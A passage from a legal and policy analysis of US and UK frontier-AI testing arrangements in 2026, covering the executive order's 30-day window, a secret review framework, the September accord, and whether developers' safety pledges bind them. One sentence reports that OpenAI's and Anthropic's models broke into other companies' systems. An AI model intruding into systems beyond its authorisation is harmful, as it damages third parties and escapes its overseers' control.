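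Developers also get a smaller benefit, which is a single point of contact. Other agencies can contribute through the institute's taskforce, so a developer can make one set of arrangements and avoid separate requests from each department. This depends on the institute keeping that role, which has been less certain since its staff began reporting informally to the White House.

A memorandum is harder for outsiders to check than a public pledge, though. Anyone can read the Seoul commitments and complain that a company has not published its safety framework. Because the memoranda are secret, people outside the institute and the developer can judge whether the two are carrying them out only from the results, which have become scarce. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer released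 its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. A developer could now miss a test that its memorandum calls for, and the public would not find out unless one of the parties disclosed it.

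## The 2026 executive order, its testing framework and the September accord

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains only instructions to his own officials, whereas the pledges and memoranda describe what developers plan to do. Developers did not sign the order and cannot breach it. Under the order, officials designed a testing framework, which they finished by the start of August and have kept secret. On 29 September, six companies signed a separate accord with the president about how they would police themselves.

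### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Officials must follow it if it is lawful. It can impose a duty on a private company only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power to do so. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress authorized it.

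An order can still affect companies if it directs officials to use an existing statute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety-test results. Trump's new order gives no such instruction. Its text in the Federal Register cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority and names no statute that would let an agency demand a model from a developer.

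In the order, "shall" assigns tasks only to officials. The attorney general "shall" prioritise certain prosecutions, and several agency heads "shall" design a framework. The order describes what developers "would be able to" do under that framework, which is the wording of an option.

### The classified threshold

Section 3, on the release of frontier models, gave officials 60 days. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to lead the work. NIST, the parent of the US institute, had only a consulting role, although the institute had been testing unreleased models for nearly two years.

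Under section 3(a), these agencies must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that the same person sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors while the government makes the final decision.

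The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition, even though biosecurity is one of the US institute's main subjects. Because the process is classified, a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model is covered. It has to ask the government, and section 3(b) lets developers "engage" the government about models still under development.

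Designating a model as "covered" does not oblige its developer to do anything. The designation's main role in the order is to identify the models that a developer may choose to share early. The order also directs officials to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to covered models "where appropriate", but it gives those bodies no claim on the developer.

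### The thirty days

The 30-day period is the order's best-known number and the one that commentators most often misreport. Under section 3(b), developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public so that they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, but gets access first. *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, instead describes access "30 days before public release".

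Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's window could open on 1 September, two months before the public launch. Under the law firm's reading, it would open on 2 October, after the banks had the model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* concludes that the wait before a public launch can be longer than 30 days.

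The thirty days are a maximum with no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the wording. The window also depends on when developers "plan" to release, so they set the date from which it is counted. Section 3 does not cover a developer that skips the partner stage and releases directly to the public, though officials would presumably count back from the public launch.

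The order should give participating developers some protection, because it makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves the terms to be settled later. If officials wrote these requirements into a signed agreement, they could well be enforceable against the government, as the confidentiality clause in Spectrum's research contract with the Air Force was.

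### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section gives officials authority to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on new AI models. The clause applies at every stage from development to distribution, and it expressly includes frontier models.

This provision withholds authority but doesn't forbid anything, so several law firms overstate its effect by calling it a ban. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* says the order "explicitly prohibits" mandatory licensing, and Fenwick says it bars the government from making the review mandatory. The government can't rely on the order to impose either requirement, but it might already have the authority to do so from another source.

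Because of the clause, the NSA director could not write to a developer that section 3 requires it to wait for the end of a review, and the officials who designed the framework could not cite section 3 as authority for a rule that every covered model needs approval before launch. If they tried, the president's own words would show a court that he had not given them that power. Since a president could hardly create a licensing system without a statute anyway, the clause may have done more to reassure the industry than to change the law.

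But section 3(c) applies only to "this section". It does not prevent an agency from using a licensing power that Congress gave it in another law, Congress from passing a new law, or the president from signing a different order. A government department could also decline to buy from developers that stay out of the framework. That would put pressure on them, and Fenwick notes that the federal government is a significant customer, but a company can release a model without selling to the government.

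The order's general provisions confirm the narrow reading. Under section 5(a), nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The Commerce Department therefore keeps any power it has over exports, and a developer cannot argue that section 3(c) took it away. This mattered in practice in June, when the government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI by other means.

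Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that "any party" can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies, its staff "or any other person". Most executive orders end with nearly identical wording, but it has practical consequences here. If a developer lent the government a model for 30 days and officials kept it for 45, or if an agency claimed section 3 as authority for a compulsory licence, the developer could not sue for breach of the order. It would need another basis, such as a contract, a trade secrets law, or the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's legal authority. Section 3(c) would be useful evidence in a case under that act, but the right to sue would come from the act.

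The same words protect developers. A hospital that wanted early access to a covered model could not use the order to sue a developer that refused. On a natural reading, the government could not either, because it would be a "party" trying to enforce the order against "any other person".

### The May draft

The administration prepared a version of the order in May, but Trump did not sign it. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft, and its instructions on cyber defence are almost word for word those of the June order. The change that drew the most attention was the cut in the review window from 90 days in the earlier proposal to 30. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* describes the final window as "narrowed", and *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum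 LessWrong, also treats the cut as the big difference.

The shorter review period was a serious loss for the testers, because three months would have allowed them to find a weakness, wait for the developer to fix it and test again. It made much less difference legally, because a developer is equally free to decline a voluntary review whether it lasts 30 days or 90.

### The framework of August 2026

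On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the framework's details and his company's next models (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

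The next day officials went through the framework with the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that attended, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when the framework itself was discussed.

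It is not clear what the companies accepted. Nolan writes that those at the meeting "agreed to the proposed arrangement", but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both accounts could be accurate. An executive can say in a meeting that a procedure looks acceptable without promising to submit any particular model to it, and officials would then have no signed document to announce.

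Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two terms. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close as possible to the launch version. Officials from several parts of the administration review it. The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access by "employees", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff.

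If she is right about the staff, taking part could slow developers down, because they use their unreleased models for their own research and programming and would lose the best one for a month. The restriction would also address a danger that launch-date testing misses, since a model can do harm inside a company long before anyone outside can use it. The order does not mention restricting employees. A developer would presumably accept the restriction as a condition of the review, and could avoid it by not submitting the model.

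The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, although the order makes no such exception. Nolan reports an argument that this could help companies that are behind the leaders, since they would face fewer regulatory hurdles, and an opposing argument that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The exclusion is odd for security reasons, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. The administration may have concluded that it had little hope of getting Chinese developers to volunteer.

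### Requests for the text

In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios cited three sources who said the White House never intended to publish the framework, and reported that only participating companies would learn the details. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the president to ask for its release. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but argued that the public should know the standards and structure of the review. The signatories also include the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

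Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework's text, list of participants and legal authority on 7 August and sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The group told the court that new models were already "moving through the secret review process" (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). In mid-September the government sent the group 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

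On 30 October the government refused to release the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. The government's letter included an index of what it was withholding, and the fullest account of that index is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), by a small news site. The index lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

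- the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a document of seven pages dated 31 July;
- a draft executive order of 24 May, also seven pages long, with discussion of legal authorities between the national cyber director's office and Justice Department lawyers;
- 28 emails and letters to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model.

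The government withheld the framework, arguing in part that its release could gravely damage national security. Nobody had published it by early November, and no developer appears to have announced a signed agreement under it since. Such agreements could exist without appearing in the index, because Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories of records that did not include individual testing agreements.

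### Legal claims about a secret document

Nobody outside the process can be sure what legal effect the framework has. Officials call it voluntary, but that may mean only that no law forces a developer to join. If the seven pages contain a form in which a developer promises to hold back a submitted model until the review ends or 30 days have passed, signing it could create a binding contract that delays a release, provided the government gives something in exchange. Section 3(c) would not prevent this, because a company that chose to sign would not be subject to a mandatory licence.

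Neither the order nor the press accounts mention such a promise, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed memoranda with other governments that disclaim legal force. It is reasonable to infer that a developer remains free to launch during a review, but few people have read the framework itself. Firm claims that it is unenforceable, or that it is a licence, are guesses about its terms.

Secrecy also limits how the government could use the framework. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency generally cannot hold someone to a rule it should have published but didn't, unless that person had actual notice of it. A small developer that was never shown the framework could hardly be held to it. The companies at the August meeting would find it harder to argue that they lacked notice.

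The only record in the index that the government identified as covering the framework's legal basis was the May draft of the order. If no other record exists, the framework probably rests on the order alone and has no independent statutory force. But the search may have been narrow, and lawyers do not always put their advice in a document that would be indexed under that subject.

Critics see more compulsion than the order's wording suggests. Allen writes that the executive branch "is now choosing which companies can release their products", and the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions since April together amount to a "de facto licensing regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used almost the same phrase to Nolan.

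The emails about trusted partners are the best evidence for this view. Developers gave the government confidential customer lists, and officials cleared names on them, starting five weeks before the framework was finished. This looks much like permission, but it is also consistent with section 3(b), under which developers may "collaborate" with the government to choose partners. Whether it was permission or collaboration depends on what would have happened to a developer that gave the model to a customer who wasn't on the cleared list, and no public record shows that. "De facto" is a fair description if companies believe that refusing would seriously harm them, but that belief does not give officials a legal power to use against a company willing to accept the harm.

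### The September accord

The administration calls the 29 September document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. It is two pages long, and one page is for signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

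Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
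3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The third layer comes closest to outside testing, but it examines the company's safeguards rather than the model's capabilities. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore approve weak controls that worked as designed. A government institute that tests a model tries to find out what it can do, whatever the company intended. The accord also lets the company choose the auditor it will "partner with", and the published accounts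 mention no deadline, no standard for passing and no duty to hold back a model that fails.

None of those accounts mentions government testing. The US institute might qualify as an "external auditor or evaluator", since those words do not exclude a public body, but a company could fully satisfy the third layer by hiring a private firm instead. The accord therefore gives the government no additional access to unreleased models.

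The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Mascellino reports that the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations", and commit to them whether or not that happens. The signatories do not ask Congress to act. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the reference to legislation vague. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

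Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". "Morally binding" resembles the honourable pledge in *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, but the parties in that case wrote their disclaimer of legal effect into the agreement. Trump's remark was not part of the accord and could not establish what the companies intended. It is still good evidence that one signatory did not think he was making a contract.

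The accord's text describes "every company" as responsible for "its own technology", which suggests parallel undertakings more than an exchange of promises. That weakens the strongest argument for a contract, which is that six companies signed together and each gave its promise in return for the others'. Mutual promises can be consideration, so a company that had paid for expensive audits might complain that another signatory had skipped them. But a court would also struggle to decide how "robust" a control has to be. The president's signature does not strengthen the case for a contract, because he promised the companies nothing in the reported text. Nor can he turn a private undertaking into law by signing it.

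## Ending an agreement and breaking one

A testing agreement can stop working in four ways. It can expire on a date or after an event that the parties named in advance. One party can withdraw by telling the other, usually with a notice period. A promise can lapse when a company or government, without telling anyone, stops acting on it or deletes it from a policy. A party can also breach the agreement by failing to do what it promised while the promise is still in force.

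In a contract, the difference between withdrawing and breaching can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a developer must give an institute each new model before launch, and either side can leave on thirty days' notice. The developer gives notice on 1 March. If it launches a model on 20 March without handing it over, it has broken the contract and the institute can sue. The institute has no claim if the developer waits until 5 April, because the contract has ended by then.

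If the same words appear in a document with no legal force, the institute cannot sue over either launch. The developer doesn't need to give notice. It can release the model untested and explain afterwards that it had already decided to leave, and no court will rule on when it left. Ending the agreement and breaking it then differ mostly in how they affect the developer's reputation. An institute will probably work again with a developer that warned it in advance, but may not trust one whose launch it read about in the news. A silent lapse may have no consequences for the developer, because often nobody notices it.

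### Duration and exit terms

| Document | When it ends | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | When regulations on substantially the same issues come into force | No terms |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | No terms | No terms |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No terms | No terms, but companies may change their approaches if they publish their reasons |
| American memoranda, 2024 and 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished |
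| British memoranda, 2025 | After 36 months for Google; no end date for Anthropic or OpenAI | Participation is voluntary throughout |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | When a president revokes or replaces it | Developers are not parties |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished, though officials call it voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No end date reported | No terms reported |

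The companies that made the White House commitments of July 2023 "intend" them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force, and the White House kept that wording in the September version. DWT paraphrased this as the commitments "will remain in effect" until then. That is firmer than the original, because a company that "intends" to keep a commitment can change its mind without contradicting the text.

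It is unclear whether the end point has already been reached. California and the European Union now regulate some of the same subjects, including safety testing and public reporting. But no single law covers all eight commitments, which range from watermarks to cancer research, and the drafters probably had federal rules in mind, since the introduction to the July text refers to "bipartisan legislation". A company that wanted to drop the commitments could argue that state and European law had replaced them, but no company appears to have announced that it has dropped them.

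The Bletchley statement contains no terms on duration or exit. The UK government's web page for the statement now carries a notice, routine on older British documents, that it dates from "the 2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government". Later ministers did not make the plan and may not feel obliged to carry it out.

The only deadline in AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments is for publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit. The text provides for companies to revise their approaches but has no provision for withdrawal. With no office to notify and no notice period, a signatory could withdraw by announcing its decision. It could also keep its name on the list and rewrite its framework until little of the original promise remained.

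Memoranda usually deal with exit more carefully. A typical American government memorandum runs for a few years and lets either party leave on written notice, often of thirty days. The Energy and Commerce departments' non-binding memorandum on AI testing follows this pattern. Even an unenforceable notice clause helps testers, because notice gives them time to finish a test, return or delete the developer's material, and tell other agencies that access is about to stop. If a confidentiality clause is binding, the parties will normally want it to outlast the memorandum, since a trade secret stays valuable after testing stops.

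Nobody outside the parties knows whether the US institute's memoranda set an end date or require Anthropic or OpenAI to give notice before leaving. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the institute "will receive early access" to major new models, but not for how long. The 2024 memoranda may have been open-ended, or an end date may have prompted their later renegotiation.

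### How governments end them

A president can revoke an executive order at any time and owes developers no notice. President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, October 2023) called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to produce guidelines on red-teaming and help make testing environments available. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting duty for developers of the largest models.

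The revocation ended, in a day, the part of Biden's policy that came closest to compelling developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that it did not cancel the companies' pledges, so these non-binding promises remained formally in place. Their survival made little practical difference to outside testing, because they had never given the government access to a model. That access came from the memoranda, which the institute kept.

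The government kept the agreements but renegotiated them to suit the new administration. Anthropic and OpenAI had little reason to resist the changes, since the government could have stopped testing altogether. A developer that had valued the institute's earlier advice on discrimination, for example, could not have required the institute to keep giving it.

### What companies have done about their pledges

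Outsiders cannot observe a test that a company decided not to run, so most studies of compliance measure what companies publish. Researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford carried out the most thorough study of the White House commitments, which covers all sixteen companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that follow the original wording, such as whether a company carries out external red-teaming. They then searched for evidence in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

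The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which joined a year after the first companies, scored 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

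Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. (The study's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but that is too high to fit the individual scores it reports.) The most informative indicator for government testing is whether companies share information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied it, through their memoranda with the US institute. Membership of the institute's consortium did not count, because the researchers found no evidence that companies shared non-public information through it.

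These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the companies had promised to publish evidence under only one commitment, the one on public reporting. A company with excellent security may prefer to say little about it. Some high scores are also too generous. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The study also does not show what the pledges changed, because a company such as OpenAI might have tested its models and published reports without them.

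The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated tracker, lists twelve signatories that had published one and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts both as failures, which brings its total to eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones.

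A missing framework after the Paris deadline is clear evidence that a company broke its promise, but a published framework may still be a poor one, so publication is only weak evidence that the promise was kept. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed the sixteen original signatories and found that most had not kept every part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, though Meta is among METR's twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that many commitments in the frameworks are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

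### Silent changes to published frameworks

Companies can also keep a framework but change its contents. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks with what each developer had told readers about its revisions. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or the strength of the obligation.

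By his strict measure, 64% of material changes were silent, meaning that a reader of the developer's own account would not have learned which commitment had changed and in what direction. Counting a general mention of the subject as disclosure lowered the figure to 30%. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Companies also replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label.

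Anyone could find these "silent" changes by comparing the old and new texts, and Anthropic has made this easy since version 2.2 of its policy by publishing marked-up copies that show every edit. The exact percentages may be off because an AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no other person coded them independently. Still, the gap between the strict and lenient figures suggests that developers often mention a subject in their announcements without revealing that they have weakened a promise about it.

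Companies made some of the largest changes openly. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators and accused them of "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers have long been alarmed about advanced AI, so their grades are probably harsh. Anthropic's change, at least, was easy to verify because the company published its new policy and its reasons. That change is best described as a withdrawal, although critics may think the company broke its promise.

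### Disputes over access in 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 Politico reported that three of four major developers had not given the UK institute access to models before release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the three were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the fourth, Google DeepMind, had provided access. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

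Computer Weekly described this as a failure to provide access that the companies had agreed to at Bletchley, but the Bletchley statement does not promise access. The companies may have broken private assurances to British officials, but outsiders cannot check what those were. Some people close to the testing reportedly disputed the story privately and said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models. The delay was temporary for Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 Sonnet the institute tested before release later that year.

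A dispute the following year over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro involved public promises. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and soon made it available to all free users, but published no report on its safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised such reports at the White House. Twenty-two days after the release, the company published a brief model card, a document describing a model and its tests. It added a 17-page account of specific evaluations on 28 April, according to TIME. The evaluations found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

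In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI organised. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK institute had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). However, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

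A breach is hard to prove even here. The White House pledge on public reports set no deadline, so Google could say it had kept its word despite publishing late. The Seoul promise to explain governments' role in assessments had no deadline either. Google also called the March release "experimental" and said a full model card would follow at the production launch. The parliamentarians rejected that label for a model anyone could use, and asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible.

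Google probably did break the spirit of both pledges, since a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model. Other companies also published reports late or not at all. OpenAI published its report on a research tool 22 days late and none on GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". By late August, xAI had published no safety report on Grok 4, released in July. Google received bad publicity and a letter from legislators, and eventually published a longer report. No regulator imposed a penalty for breaking the pledges.

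### The White House request of September 2026

Access can also stop when neither the developer nor the testing institute wants to end it. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also gives the stated aim, which was to make sure that American systems were secure before foreign partners received them.

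A senior administration official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers, and had announced that only a set of American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners.

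Both companies' memoranda with the British government are voluntary, so the published documents gave the UK institute nothing to enforce. The institute's unpublished access agreements might be stronger, but no British official appears to have accused either company of breaking one. The White House needed no legal power to ask the companies to withhold the models, and they were free to agree.

A binding contract with the British government would have put the companies in a more difficult position. A court may excuse a company from performing a contract if a new law or a valid government order forbids it, but usually not if a government merely asks it not to perform. Anthropic would therefore have had to refuse the White House's request or risk a claim from the British government. Its lawyers would probably have foreseen this and asked for an exception for requests from the US government.

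On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give the UK institute early access. Reuters relayed the story in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but had received no response from Trump's representatives or the two companies, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. If the Telegraph was right, the restriction ended as informally as it had begun, less than three weeks after it became public.

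### Legal consequences outside the agreements

A company that breaks an unenforceable pledge may still violate a law against deceptive statements. The most familiar American example is the ban on deceptive practices in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Under the FTC's test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

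Suppose a developer advertises that government experts test all its models before launch, and a hospital buys a model partly for that reason. If the developer had secretly stopped the tests, the FTC would have a reasonable case against it. The developer would be much safer if it had openly withdrawn from testing and corrected its advertising before the hospital bought the model.

DWT noted in 2023 that the FTC had already treated broken public promises as deceptive in other industries. Facebook, for example, told users that they could keep information private and then let others see it. In 2012 it settled the FTC's case without a fine but agreed to an order about its future conduct, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5, so a company may face little initial penalty for breaking a pledge.

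The FTC has also acted when a company rewrote a promise after breaking it. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, rented out customers' personal information after promising in its privacy policy not to, and later changed the policy to allow it. The company settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The case suggests that quietly revising a promise is risky, though renting out personal data harms customers more concretely than cancelling a model test would. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the White House or Seoul pledges, and its retreat from the Rytr order makes one less likely soon.

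Securities law protects investors, and its main federal fraud rule covers sales of shares in private as well as public companies. To win damages under that rule, shareholders must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. General statements of good intentions rarely meet this test. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the health insurer Cigna because the company's statements about its commitment to following regulations were too generic for investors to rely on.

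More specific claims about safety are riskier. The coal company Massey Energy had told investors about its safety record and low injury rates before an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. Shareholders sued, a judge allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it told investors that an institute had tested all its major models when it knew that two had gone untested. Shareholders would still have to show a loss, such as a fall in the share price when the truth came out. Regulators can act without showing a loss. In 2024 two investment advisers paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI, although those claims did not concern safety tests.

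California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies more directly. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The rules cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false statements about its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

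The framework must cover the company's use of outside evaluators, so a voluntary testing arrangement could become enforceable. If a developer wrote in its framework that the US institute would test every new frontier model before release, and then released one untested, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though the institute could not sue. But the company can choose vaguer wording, such as saying it uses outside evaluators "where appropriate", or put its firmest promises in a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic, for instance, has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and Zhu found that part of the compliance framework follows the wording of the California law almost exactly.

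The difference between withdrawal and breach matters again under SB 53. A developer that ignores a rule in its framework risks a penalty, but it can lawfully change the rule first if the new framework still meets the statute's requirements. It must publish a materially changed version, with a justification, within thirty days, though Zhu points out that it does not have to list each commitment it has changed. A company might also argue that it changed a rule internally the day before a launch and was still within the thirty days for telling the public.

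In February 2026 the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul promises made an early accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and interpreted the relevant passage more narrowly. The group could not take its complaint to court, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

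## Why no agreement lets a government delay a release

Penalties for breaking a safety promise mostly come after a model is public. To stop a release beforehand, a government needs the power to delay it, and none of the published agreements from 2023 to 2026 grants that power. People who suggest otherwise usually confuse this with a developer's promise to wait or with the time testing takes.

A developer might give an institute a new model and set the launch for four weeks later so that the tests can finish. This may delay the release, but the developer chose the date and can bring it forward. If the developer also promises the institute in writing not to launch before the tests end, that promise may or may not be a contract, and it applies only to the company that made it. A government with the power to delay releases could use it even against a developer that had promised nothing and wanted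 to launch immediately.

The argument that the testing institutes have no such power rests on four premises:

1. A government agency may stop a lawful release only if the law gives it authority to do so.
2. An agreement with a developer cannot add to an agency's legal authority, although a developer can bind itself by contract to wait.
3. No published document contains a developer's promise to a government that it will wait.
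4. The US institute's parent agency has research and standards functions, and the UK institute has no statutory powers.

### Authority from law

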